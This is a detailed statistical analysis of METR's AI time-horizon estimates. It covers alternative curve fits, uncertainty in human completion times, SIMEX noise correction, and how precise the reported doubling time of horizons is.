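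In the same note, METR tried eleven alternatives to its fit, partly to reduce the influence of failures on very short tasks. It focused on Opus 4.6, whose horizon is closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks and therefore depends most on the choice of curve. METR warned that it had not spent long on each alternative and that some might contain mistakes.

One alternative gives all AI models the same slope and lets only their horizons differ. METR arrived at it by reconsidering the penalty that pulls slopes towards zero. That pull has little justification, but pulling slopes towards their average might be sensible. Predictions on data left out of the fit kept improving as METR strengthened the penalty towards the average, so it adopted the limiting case, a single slope.

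Another alternative, the reliability ceiling, multiplies the logistic curve by 0.995, so even a trivial task has a 1 in 200 chance of failure. METR based this loosely on research into how often people fail trivial tasks.

METR's local linear fit (LOESS) is non-parametric, meaning that it assumes no overall shape for the curve. It estimates the success rate at each human completion time from the closest half of the data, giving the nearest tasks the most weight. It can follow bends that a logistic curve would miss, but each estimate depends on fewer tasks, and the estimated success rate doesn't have to fall as tasks get longer. If results dip partway, as Opus 4.5's did on 2- to 4-hour tasks, the fitted curve can fall below 50% and rise above it again, so more than one task length could be the 50% horizon.

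The other alternatives included curves with thicker tails and fits that minimise squared error, which reduces the influence of failures on easy tasks. One alternative allowed for correlation between runs on the same task, but METR set the correlation at 0.1, far below the 2/3 that GPT-5's results suggest. The correction was mild, because at 0.1 six runs count as much as four independent runs.

For Opus 4.6, the choice among reasonable methods changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models, by up to 35%, and many raised the 80% horizons, by up to 100%. The table gives approximate figures for three alternatives, calculated from percentages in METR's analysis of noise in human times by undoing the adjustment for noise. The Weibull curve, which Hamilton used, treats failure at a task like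 a death in a survival study.

| Statistical model | 50% horizon, all tasks | 50% horizon, private tasks | 80% horizon, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 12.0 hours | 7.2 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.0 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Weibull curve | 11.2 hours | 7.5 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Shared slope | 8.4 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.6 hours |

The reliability ceiling makes little difference, probably because it is too high. It allows for one failure in 200 on trivial tasks, but Opus 4.6 failed about one run in 50 on tasks of up to 4 minutes, so most of those failures still flatten the fitted curve.

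The shared slope makes the largest difference in the table. The 50% and 80% horizons imply a shared slope of about 0.58 per doubling, compared with 0.41 for Opus 4.6's own curve. The two curves cross at about 3.5 hours, where both predict 68% success. Their predictions differ by at most about 5 percentage points for tasks of up to 8 hours, but the shared slope gives a 50% horizon of 8.4 hours and Opus 4.6's own slope gives 12. The difference in predicted success grows to 11 points at 30 hours, where TH1.1 has hardly any tasks.

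### Predicting results on held-out families

A more flexible curve can always follow existing data more closely, so METR compared the alternatives on data left out of the fit. For each AI model and task family, METR removed the AI model's runs on that family, refitted the curve and predicted the missing results. It removed whole families because an AI model's results on some tasks in a family help predict its results on the others. The shared slope had the smallest errors by both squared error and likelihood.

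In METR's interpretation, estimating a separate slope for each AI model adds more noise than it is worth. In the earlier example of the variance formula, with 30 tasks and a 16-hour horizon, uncertainty about the slope widened the interval from a factor of 3 in each direction to a factor of 5.6. Pooling the slope across 20 AI models should remove much of this uncertainty, but not all of it, because the models all take the same tasks.

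The test is weaker evidence about Opus 4.6 in particular. A shared slope can predict best on average even if one AI model has a flatter curve. If Opus 4.6's success rate falls more slowly with task length than other AI models' rates do, the shared slope underestimates its horizon.

The test was also not very sensitive, because most of the held-out runs are on tasks for which all the curves make similar predictions. The local linear fit, the Weibull curve and most of the logistic fits, including the one with the mistaken penalty, had similar errors. Since the test barely separated the mistaken calculation from the corrected one, it cannot determine which of two models is more accurate when their horizons differ by 20%.

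### A shared curve from human time to difficulty

METR said in its January 2026 note on limitations that a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces joined together, would be better than the logistic curve, as long as it never predicted higher success on longer tasks. METR had kept the logistic curve partly because it is easy to understand and quick to fit, and partly because the suite has too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra unknowns. In March, METR fitted a monotone spline separately to each AI model, but it did not do better than logistic curves with a shared slope.

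In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian found a way around the shortage of tasks, which was to fit one spline to all 26 AI models in their data. Where METR's equation adds the same difficulty for every doubling of human time, theirs lets the data determine how difficulty rises:

log odds of success = α − β f(log t)

Here α is the ability of the AI model and f converts human time into difficulty. f can rise at different rates in different places, but it cannot fall. Both f and β are the same for every AI model. A bend in the curve is easier to detect when it appears in the results of many AI models, because one model's results on a few dozen tasks could not reliably reveal it.

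Their second statistical model keeps f but no longer assumes that all tasks of the same length are equally hard:

difficulty of a task = f(log t) + family effect + task effect

The two effects are random amounts with an average of zero. For example, if AI models find questions about Wikipedia easier than their human times suggest, all tasks in that family share a negative family effect. The fit estimates how much families and tasks vary, and lets that variation change with human time. Moss (2026) had earlier used Bayesian methods to fit a related statistical model with random differences between tasks, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*.

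A task can also suit one AI model better than its general difficulty suggests, so Nguyen and Fithian let each AI model's success probability on each task vary around the predicted value. This makes an AI model's runs on the same task correlated, as they must be if 83% of the sets of runs are unanimous, and it reduces the influence of tasks with many runs. Their fit uses one correlation for all AI models and difficulties, whereas in Zhao's statistical model the correlation rises with human time. The two are compatible because only Zhao's correlation includes differences in general difficulty between tasks of the same length.

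METR's calculation has no family effects. It accounts for the similarity of tasks within a family only by weighting each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in the family, and by redrawing whole families. The weights for a family add up to √n. By the formula for correlated observations, that total is right if the correlation between any two tasks in the family is 1/(√n + 1). This correlation is 0.41 for a family of two and 0.18 for a family of 20, but METR has given no evidence that the correlation falls with family size in this way. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimate the similarity from the results.

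Fitting explicit family effects requires assuming that they follow a normal distribution, which resampling families does not. Including family effects can improve the estimate, while resampling measures how much an estimate would vary with other families. METR could combine the two methods by redrawing families and refitting the more detailed model each time, though this would take far more computing than refitting a logistic curve.

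### The test over five groups of families

Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families into five groups. They fitted each statistical model to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, holding out each group in turn. This is a stricter test of a shared slope than METR's, because when METR held out a family for one AI model, the other AI models' results on that family could still influence the common slope.

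They used four scores, each with three ways of weighting tasks and families, for 12 comparisons in all. Two of the scores measure the error in the whole curve. The other two depend only on the horizons. The score for the 50% horizon, for example, counts failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on tasks longer than it, so a horizon does badly if many results fall on the wrong side. (To reduce noise, Nguyen and Fithian averaged this over horizons from 45% to 55%.)

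The shared slope did better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was the comparison for the 50% horizon with all tasks weighted equally, one of only three that directly test METR's headline figure. The case for the shared slope is therefore stronger for the curve as a whole than for the 50% horizon.

Both of Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models then beat the shared slope on all 12. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons of about 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual AI models, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The evidence is convincing only when the results are pooled.

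### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

The gain comes from a bend in f. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks hardly become more difficult for AI models. Outside this range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

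Suppose the log odds of success normally fall by 0.6 per doubling of human time, but by only 0.1 in the flat stretch. If an AI model's ability improves by 0.3 on the log-odds scale, its horizon would normally grow by half a doubling, or about 40%. In the flat stretch, the same improvement would add three doublings, making the horizon eight times as long. An error of 0.3 in the estimate of ability there could likewise put the horizon off by a factor of eight, so an interval that reflects this uncertainty might have to cover most of the stretch.

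Some AI models have success rates that barely change over a range of task lengths. METR's intervals for these models extend only about a factor of 2 each way, because a logistic curve can't follow that flat range. Nguyen and Fithian compared the fitted curves with observed success rates for six AI models whose published horizons are between 2 and 15 minutes. Their own fits followed the flat range, which changed the 50% horizons substantially and moved some of them outside METR's 95% intervals.

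A straight line fitted to a nonlinear relationship also depends on which task lengths the suite contains. Adding long tasks can change the line's slope and shift the horizons of AI models that fail nearly all of the added tasks. This may be part of why the horizons of both GPT-4 versions fell between TH1 and TH1.1.

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) found, as Nguyen and Fithian did, that human time is a good guide to difficulty over the range as a whole. Liu and colleagues estimated the difficulty of METR's 170 original tasks from AI models' results on those tasks and on other tests, without using human times, and then compared the estimates with human time. A straight line between difficulty and log human time accounted for 81% of the variation. This does not rule out the flat stretch, which covers only about four of the nearly 17 doublings between 1 second and 30 hours, so a straight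 line can fit well overall and still be wrong there.

After rescaling, Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates, α, match METR's log horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. An ability estimate uses results from tasks of every length, so a bend in one part of the range has little effect on it. METR's chart therefore still appears to measure overall ability well, even where the number of minutes is wrong. A published horizon of 8 minutes ranks an AI model correctly among the others, but the model's success rate on 8-minute tasks may not be 50%.

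### Whether the published intervals are wide enough

METR concluded in March that horizons generally stayed inside its intervals under reasonable choices. It also guessed that more complex statistical models, including those that separate a task's difficulty for AI models from the time it takes humans, were unlikely to give horizons outside those intervals. Seven months later, Nguyen and Fithian fitted such a statistical model, and some of the resulting horizons fell outside METR's intervals.

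The two findings mostly concern different AI models. METR focused on Opus 4.6, whose horizon is far above the flat stretch, and most of its alternatives were smooth curves that would also miss a local bend. Its non-parametric fits could follow the bend, but each was based on only one AI model's results. For AI models with horizons of a few minutes, the exceptions are good evidence that the published intervals are too narrow or centred in the wrong place.

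For the strongest AI models, Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly coincide with the shared-slope curve, which is some evidence that the bend in f doesn't matter there. This agreement doesn't confirm METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, because all three curves assume a common slope, and METR's own analysis implies an estimate of 8.4 hours under that assumption.

That figure lies well inside METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but the upper limit is more than 12 times the lower, so nearly any sensible method would give an estimate in that range. The interval also has to allow for sampling error around whichever estimate is right. Using the shared slope and only the private tasks gives 5.8 hours, just above the lower limit. If the sampling error around that estimate were a factor of 2 each way, horizons as low as 2.9 hours would be plausible, but METR's interval excludes them.

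Most of METR's alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent AI models, so the better correction for Opus 4.6 would be to lower the estimate rather than widen its interval. If errors from the choice of curve were instead equally likely in either direction and independent of sampling error, they would widen the interval only slightly. For example, combining a factor of 1.5 each way from the choice of curve with a factor of 2 from sampling gives a factor of 2.2.

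The choice of slope matters even more for the upper limit. In the idealised suite of about 80 tasks, the upper limit for an AI model with a 16-hour horizon was about 60 times the horizon. If the slope were known to be 0.6 per doubling, the upper limit would be about 2.5 times the horizon. Most of the gap between Opus 4.6's estimate and its upper limit of 66 hours therefore probably comes from uncertainty about its slope. Assuming that all models share a slope would lower the limit sharply, but the narrower interval would be justified only if Opus 4.6 really has the same slope as the other models.

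TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so tests on held-out families cannot check the curve beyond that point. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising in a straight line for longer tasks, such as those Kinniment and colleagues added in TH2. If the curve flattened again between a day and a week, a small gain in ability would look like a large jump on METR's chart.

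## Uncertainty in human completion times, which the intervals leave out

METR's bootstrap holds human times fixed, so a task listed at 16 hours counts as exactly 16 hours in every resample, whether that figure comes from timing several people who finished the task or from a researcher's guess. METR has only a guess for most of the tasks that matter for measuring the strongest AI models.

### How METR sets the times

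For HCAST tasks, METR paid contractors to work in the same software environment as the AI models, and recorded their screens so that staff could check for cheating. The contractors earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other contractors. The listed time for each task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average taken on the log scale. If one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the geometric mean is 4 hours and the ordinary average is 5. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because people's times are roughly symmetric on a log scale and because it predicts AI models' results better. METR has said ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

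METR assigned human times differently in the other two collections. For SWAA, METR employees did the tasks in a web application that stopped the clock as soon as they answered. RE-Bench tasks have no point at which they are finished. People had 8 hours to score as high as they could, and METR lists every task at that time limit.

If nobody attempted a task, or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with help from an expert. The estimates draw on informal trial runs and the times for similar tasks. TH1 had 21 estimated times. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the times in TH1.1 are estimates, or about 66 of the 228 tasks.

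Most of the long tasks have estimated times. METR timed people on 6 of the 14 tasks of 8 hours or more in TH1, but on only 5 of the 31 in TH1.1. The other 26, or 84%, have estimates, compared with about 20% of the shorter tasks. TH1.1 also has five RE-Bench tasks, which may be the five that METR counts as timed. If they are, METR has no measured finishing time for any task of 8 hours or more.

### How large the errors are

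In METR's research note of March 2026, Alexander Barry estimated the noise by comparing successful attempts at the same task. Barry modeled each person's time as the task's true time multiplied by a random factor, and found that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the true time. The natural logarithm of the random factor has a standard deviation of 0.78. Averaging n attempts divides this standard deviation by √n, so with four successes, 80% of listed times would be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true time. The estimate also fits METR's remark about averages, since this much noise should make the ordinary average of four attempts exceed their geometric mean by about 26%.

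Barry measured the error in estimates using tasks that were estimated first and successfully attempted later. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4, with a standard deviation of 1.05, so a researcher's estimate is less reliable than one timed attempt.

Even a standard deviation of 1.05 may be too low. In an online comment, Barry recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both estimated and measured times, only 60% of estimates were within a factor of 3 of the measured average. A standard deviation of 1.05 would put about 70% within that range. Lowering that to 60% would take a standard deviation of about 1.3, which would put 80% of estimates within a factor of 5 instead of 4. Both comparisons also cover only tasks that somebody managed to finish, and the length of a task that nobody has finished is probably harder to estimate.

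### Why the longest tasks are probably overestimated

Random errors make some listed times too long and others too short, but they do not cancel out among the tasks with the longest listed times. Those tasks rank highest partly because their times were overestimated.

Suppose 30 tasks really take 4 hours and 10 really take 16 hours, and researchers estimate these times with the noise that Barry found. About a quarter of the 4-hour tasks will get estimates above 8 hours, and about a quarter of the 16-hour tasks will get estimates below 8 hours. About 15 tasks will then have estimates above 8 hours, and half of those will really take 4 hours. The typical estimate in this group will be nearly 20 hours.

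Suppose an AI model solves every 4-hour task and no 16-hour task. It passes half of the tasks listed above 8 hours, so its horizon looks like nearly 20 hours, even though it fails every 16-hour task. It also fails about 10% of the tasks listed below 8 hours, because a few of them are really 16-hour tasks. In the data, its success rate therefore drops only from about 90% to 50%, instead of from 100% to 0%.

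Noise in the human times therefore flattens the fitted curve and, like METR's mistaken penalty, lengthens the 50% horizons of AI models near the top of the suite. It also shortens 80% horizons, because some long tasks are listed as short, and a model's failures on them are counted at lengths where it should nearly always succeed.

### Estimating the effect by adding more noise

Nobody can strip the noise out of METR's listed times, but adding more is easy. Barry used a technique called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which adds noise in increasing amounts, observes how the horizon responds and extends the pattern backwards to zero noise. For each AI model, the steps are:

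1. Take the existing noise as known. Its standard deviation is 0.78/√n for a task with n successful attempts and 1.05 for an estimated task. SWAA tasks count as exact.
2. Multiply every listed time by a random factor. The variance of the added noise is λ times the variance of the existing noise, so λ = 1 adds as much again. Make 200 altered datasets for each value of λ.
3. Fit the usual curve to each altered dataset and record the horizon.
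4. Fit the equation (horizon with added noise) = (published horizon) × e^(bλ) to the results, which gives a value for b.
5. Set λ to −1. This cancels the noise already in the data, so the estimate without noise is the published horizon × e^(−b).

Removing the noise lowers Opus 4.6's horizon under METR's standard curve from the published 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, a 36% reduction. This removal divides the horizon by e^b, so e^b must be about 1.57. Doubling the noise variance would multiply the horizon by the same factor, raising it from 12 hours to about 19.

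The last step is weak because it extends a trend into a region where there can be no data. Barry fitted an exponential curve, but a straight line through the same two points (12 hours with no added noise and 19 hours at λ = 1) would reach about 5 hours at λ = −1. The simulated horizons also vary widely. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the middle 95% of results ran from no change to an increase of 150%. Barry could not rule out any correction between zero and a 60% reduction, and asked readers not to "over-anchor" on the numbers.

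Barry repeated the exercise with other curves and with the private tasks alone. The figures are 50% horizons for Opus 4.6:

| Statistical model | All tasks, published times | All tasks, adjusted for noise | Private tasks, adjusted for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Weibull curve | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 5.2 hours |
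| Shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.6 hours |

The adjustment brings the four methods' results much closer together. The shared slope hardly changes, probably because it depends on 20 AI models, most of which have horizons at lengths where METR timed people on most of the tasks. Noise in the longest tasks can flatten Opus 4.6's own curve but has much less effect on a slope shared by all the models. The corrections for noise and for Opus 4.6's flat slope therefore overlap heavily, so applying both in full would be a mistake.

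With private tasks only, all four adjusted estimates are close to 5.3 hours, the lower limit of METR's published interval. These point estimates have their own sampling error, so the true horizon on private tasks could well be below the interval.

Opus 4.6 is an extreme case. Barry found that noise had no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of AI models before Opus 4.5. The 80% horizons were consistently too low, perhaps by about 20%, though this estimate is again very uncertain.

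### Capping the long tasks at 8 hours

Barry also tried a much simpler change, capping every listed time at 8 hours. Several tasks almost certainly do take that long, so the cap is a cautious way to remove exaggerated times. It lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by 10 to 15% and affected older models less.

Shortening the listed times would lower the horizons even if they were all correct, so the drop does not show that METR overestimated the times. Some horizons stayed above 8 hours, which is more useful to know because it means a few implausibly long estimates cannot be the main reason these horizons are so long.

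The cap cannot replace SIMEX because it leaves most of the errors in place. In the example of 40 tasks, all 15 tasks listed above 8 hours would be listed at exactly 8, but half of them would actually take 4 hours. The cap would also leave a 2-hour task listed at 6 hours unchanged.

### Attempts that failed

Leaving out failed attempts may cause an error in the opposite direction, by making tasks look shorter than they are. Of about 460 attempts at the HCAST tasks in TH1, METR used only the 286 that succeeded. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 4 hours, and a third gives up after 8. METR would list the task at 2.8 hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times. Counting the third person as finishing at 8 hours would raise the mean to 4 hours, and even that is too low, because that person would have needed more time.

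Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, can use such incomplete attempts. It treats the third attempt as evidence that the task takes that person more than 8 hours. METR chose not to do this because contractors often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, such as lacking the expertise, getting bored or being interrupted. The pay scheme also encouraged them to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Kwa and colleagues fitted a horizon curve to the contractors' own attempts and got a horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to 8 hours per task.

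Whether to leave out a failed attempt depends on why it failed. The listed time is meant for a skilled person, so METR has good reason to leave out people who lacked the skill. It has less reason to leave out attempts that ended because of boredom or interruptions, since long attempts are more likely to end this way and excluding them leaves too many quick ones. Kwa and colleagues accepted that their method makes listed times too short, especially for longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed.

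ErnestScribbler posted a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026 that estimates the uncertainty in human completion times and carries it through to the horizons. It allows for three things that METR's calculation ignores: failed attempts, the small number of attempts per task, and the guesswork for tasks where no person succeeded. Taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28 to 47%. AI wrote practically all of the code for the reanalysis.

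For Opus 4.6, an increase of that size would offset much of the SIMEX correction. Applying both to the standard estimate would give about 10 or 11 hours. But the argument about failed attempts is weakest for the longest tasks. METR estimated most of their lengths rather than measuring them from successful attempts, so the bias would affect those estimates only if researchers based them on the listed times of similar, shorter tasks.

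### Why shared errors matter more than random ones

The fitted curve depends only on the ratio h/t. If METR doubled every listed time, the curve would fit equally well with h doubled, so an error shared by all tasks changes the horizon by the same factor. An error in one task's time changes the horizon by only a fraction of that error, and independent errors across many tasks mostly cancel.

If the listed times of 30 equally informative tasks are typically wrong by a factor of 2.3 and the errors are independent, their combined effect on the log horizon is √30 times smaller than a single error. The horizon is then typically wrong by a factor of only about 1.16. In the earlier example of 30 tasks with one run each, such errors would widen the interval only from a factor of 2.5 each way to 2.6. But if all 30 times are too long by a factor of 2.3, the horizon is too long by the same factor.

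ErnestScribbler's results show the same contrast. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%, which on the log scale would turn a factor of 2 each way into 2.2. But a systematic error as large as the spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is close to the factor of 2.2 that corresponds to Barry's standard deviation of 0.78.

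METR's bootstrap already captures some of the independent error, because different resamples include different tasks and therefore different mixtures of errors in the completion times. The intervals miss the flattening that these errors cause, because every resample is about as noisy as the original data. They also miss shared errors entirely, because those are the same in every resample.

For the times to share an error of a factor of 2.3, METR's contractors would have to be much slower or faster, as a group, than the skilled people the horizon is supposed to describe. That is quite possible, because "skilled" is a loose standard. METR has said that top engineers, such as the employees of AI companies, would be faster than its contractors. On the real jobs from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took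 a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. AI models performed roughly as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

This last gap exists partly because METR deliberately measures people who are new to the project. A company that wants to know how much of its experienced staff's work an AI model could do may still need to divide the published horizon by a large number, and the intervals in METR's chart don't include that adjustment.

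If the human times for all tasks are off by the same factor, the error cancels when comparing two AI models, and ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Errors that depend on a task's length are harder to dismiss. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead inflates the horizons of weak AI models but has little effect on those of strong ones. If researchers consistently misjudge the length of long tasks, only the strongest models' horizons are wrong, and METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that this could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

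METR's better contractors may also have worked on its harder tasks. The listed times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, and the estimated horizons of the strongest AI models would be too low. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data needed to do so.

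## How precise the doubling time is

METR's work is best known for the trend in its time horizons, which it summarizes as a doubling time. The doubling time can be more precise than the horizons themselves because some of their errors cancel out. Errors that don't cancel have moved the published doubling time by more than its uncertainty interval suggests.

### From horizons to a doubling time

Kwa and colleagues took the logarithm of each leading AI model's horizon, plotted it against the release date and fitted a straight line by ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared vertical distances from the points to the line:

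log₂ h = a + bD

D is the release date in days. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the horizon adds 1 to the left side, so b is the number of doublings per day and 1/b is the doubling time.

The calculation is easy to follow with six of the AI models on TH1.1, using the horizons METR published in January 2026:

| AI model | Released | Days since GPT-4 | Horizon in minutes | log₂ h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
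| GPT-4 (first version) | 14 March 2023 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 6 November 2023 | 237 | 3.6 | 1.85 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 713 | 60 | 5.91 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 764 | 121 | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 | 214 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 986 | 320 | 8.32 |

The fitted line rises by 0.0073 doublings per day, which gives a doubling time of 137 days. METR's figure, from 11 AI models, is 131 days.

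The two early points affect the slope most because they are furthest from the average date. The doubling time would be 151 days without the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 112 days without the first version.

METR also uses its bootstrap to calculate a 95% interval for the doubling time. Each resample of task families, tasks and runs gives every AI model a new horizon, and a line fitted to these horizons gives a new doubling time. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of 10,000 such doubling times. The release dates and the list of AI models are the same in every resample.

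### The published figures

Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to early 2025. METR recalculated it in January 2026 with newer AI models and the larger suite:

| Data | Period | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 166 to 240 | 3.4 times |
| TH1 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 162 to 223 | 3.6 times |
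| TH1.1, with TH1 horizons before 2023 | Since 2019 | 196 days | None given | 3.6 times |
| TH1 | Since 2023 | 165 days | 129 to 211 | 4.6 times |
| TH1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 | 6.9 times |
| TH1 | Since 2024 | 109 days | None given | 10 times |
| TH1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | None given | 17 times |

A doubling time of 107 to 161 days corresponds to annual growth of about 5 to 11 times, so two people who accept this interval could still expect very different horizons a year later, even though it looks narrow next to the intervals for single horizons.

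The doubling time depends more on the choice of period than on the choice of suite. On TH1, it is 196 days if the line starts in 2019 and 109 days if it starts in 2024, which is far outside the interval for the longer period. Switching to TH1.1 did not change the slope of the line since 2019. It lowered GPT-4's horizons, which are in the middle of that period, and raised those of the latest models. This bent the series, and METR found that the line fitted slightly less well.

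METR gave no interval for the figures since 2024, but a rough one can be calculated. GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 came out 560 days apart, or 6.3 doublings at 89 days each. If the two models' horizons have independent errors of up to a factor of 2 each way, the 95% interval for the doubling time is about 72 to 114 days. The speed-up since 2024 is therefore probably real on these tasks, but its size is uncertain.

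Two other estimates of the doubling time are close to those for TH1.1. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a paper on whether organisations will build software instead of buying it, estimates 129 days since 2023, but it relies on METR's horizons and so adds little independent support. For TH2, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. That figure depends heavily on the times assigned to very long tasks, most of which are estimates. If those estimates were double the true times, an AI model that METR places at 40 hours would really have a horizon of 20 hours. That would remove one of the roughly nine doublings since the first GPT-4, and growth over the whole period would be about 11% slower.

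### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

If every horizon estimate is twice as long as it should be, the trend line sits one doubling too high, but its slope doesn't change. Much of the error in the horizons shifts all of them together in this way, so Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope than in any single horizon.

The slope of the line changes when the error differs between its two ends. Over three years, a doubling time of 131 days gives 8.4 doublings. If the early horizons are measured at twice their true length and the late ones at half, the true growth was 10.4 doublings and the true doubling time is 106 days. If the errors are reversed, the true growth was 6.4 doublings and the true doubling time is 172 days. These are the largest changes in the doubling time that twofold errors at the two ends can cause, and errors that large at both ends would be unlikely.

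How wide the interval should be therefore depends on which AI models share their errors. Imagine five AI models released at the start of the three years and five at the end, each with a horizon interval that extends a factor of 2 either way:

| Errors in the ten horizons | 95% interval for the doubling time |
|---|---|
| One error common to all ten | 131 days exactly |
| A separate error for each AI model | 122 to 142 days |
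| One error for the early five, an unrelated one for the late five | 112 to 158 days |

Errors specific to one AI model partly average out within each group of five, which narrows the interval for the doubling time. Testing more models of similar ability doesn't reduce the errors that a whole group shares.

The last row is the most realistic. GPT-4's horizon depends on tasks of a few minutes and Opus 4.5's on tasks of several hours, so a resample can easily contain unusually easy short tasks and unusually hard long ones. The horizons of AI models released within a few months of each other depend on much the same tasks.

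The interval reflects this shared error only if each resample gives all the AI models the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues explain the error by saying that a draw of easy tasks raises every horizon, which implies that their resamples did this. METR's March 2026 note describes separate bootstraps for each AI model, but it is about single horizons rather than the trend. The width of METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 suggests that the trend used shared draws. That interval, 107 to 161 days, resembles the last row of the table, whereas eleven AI models spread evenly over the period, with a separate error of a factor of 2 for each, would have given about 116 to 150. This evidence is indirect, because the true release dates are uneven and some horizons have wider intervals than others.

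### Tilts that resampling misses

The bootstrap accounts for tilts in the trend line caused by random sampling, but not for any tilt that is the same in every resample. METR's data have several possible sources of such constant tilts.

METR's fitting procedure included a mistaken penalty until March 2026. The penalty raised the horizons of strong AI models and lowered those of weak ones, which made the trend line too steep. It affects all the January figures. If the correction lowered the latest horizons by 20%, the most METR reported, and left the early ones unchanged, a doubling time of 131 days would become 136. If it also raised the early horizons, the doubling time would be slightly longer still.

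Noise in the human times has a similar effect. Barry found that it lengthened the 50% horizons of the newest AI models and hardly affected those of older ones. From the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours, or 7.7 doublings. Barry's correction reduces the 12 hours to 7.6 hours, which leaves 7.0 doublings and makes the doubling time between the two models 9% longer. With private tasks only, Opus 4.6's corrected horizon is 5.3 hours, and the doubling time is about 18% longer than the uncorrected one, if GPT-4's horizon stays the same.

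A larger example comes from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real problems from open-source software projects. Kwa and colleagues used published scores to calculate horizons on it and found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for AI models from 2024 on their own tasks. Its human times are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code a little. For the easiest tasks, these estimates were much lower than the times METR's contractors took, which shortened the horizons of the weakest AI models most and made growth look faster. Kwa and colleagues thought this might explain the difference in doubling times, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

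The difference between shifts and tilts also explains why ErnestScribbler's reanalysis never moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. Counting failed attempts, for instance, raised horizons by 28 to 47%. Even if the 28% applied at one end of the line and the 47% at the other, the line would tilt by only 0.2 doublings, and a doubling time of 131 days would become 128 or 134.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's better contractors worked on its harder tasks. If the people who did the long tasks were 1.5 times as fast as those who did the short ones, the late horizons would be too short by that factor relative to the early ones. The true doubling time would then be about 122 days instead of 131. Some known biases therefore lengthen the estimated doubling time and others shorten it, each by perhaps 5 to 20%. None alone would overturn the conclusion that horizons on these tasks have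 doubled in well under a year, but together they could easily matter as much as the sampling error.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But about 3.1 of the 7.7 doublings from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 were at horizons of 2 to 30 minutes, a range where they found that a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. The doubling time since 2023 may therefore be a poor guide to how fast horizons will grow at lengths where each doubling takes a larger gain in ability.

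### A new set of tasks

METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 days in TH1 to 131 days in TH1.1, which is within the old interval of 129 to 211 days. METR cautioned that this interval shows how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, while TH1 and TH1.1 share most of theirs.

The caveat makes the change more surprising. TH1 gives a growth rate of 2.2 doublings per year, with a standard error of 0.28, and TH1.1 gives 2.8. The difference is about twice the standard error. If METR had drawn 162 new longer tasks from the same pool, a difference at least this large would occur about 1 time in 10, because the second estimate would also have an error. But 89 of the longer tasks are in both suites, and their errors should mostly cancel. The overlap formula used earlier for single horizons gives a probability of about 1 in 200, or about 1 in 17 if all 53 revised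 tasks count as new.

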